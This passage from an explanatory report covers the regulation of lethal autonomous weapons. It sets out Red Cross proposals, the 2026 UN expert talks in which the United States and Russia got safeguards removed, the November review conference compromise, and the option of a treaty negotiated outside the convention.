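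None of these proposals would clearly ban a supervised battery that shoots down rockets. The Red Cross limits resemble the target type, area and expiry time that a careful commander would specify in a firing rule anyway. A rule that lets a battery fire at any aircraft that does not answer IFF would be harder to reconcile with the proposals, since most such aircraft have people aboard. Automatic return fire is also disputable, because it is aimed at a gun but kills the crew. The main opponents of a treaty therefore cannot base their case on defence against rockets alone, although they can fairly ask for wording that protects it.

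### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

A group of government experts met twice in 2026. Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reports that the group's task, when the first session opened in March, was to agree on a non-binding text that could prepare the way for negotiations. That month the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons on 5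 September, at the end of the second session.

The United States and Russia had first got several safeguards removed, including human review of targets, requirements to operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethics, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, in a closed session that smaller delegations struggled to follow. The reliability requirement would have given reviewers an international basis for asking how many trials a weapon had completed without failure.

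Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report significantly watered down, but says a record number of countries now support negotiations on binding rules. A News reports that 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument.

The decision then fell to the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections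 also led to several meetings being cancelled that week.

The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments are reasonable, because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just discuss its elements, but any one of the countries that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028.

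Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of the United States, Russia or Israel, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.
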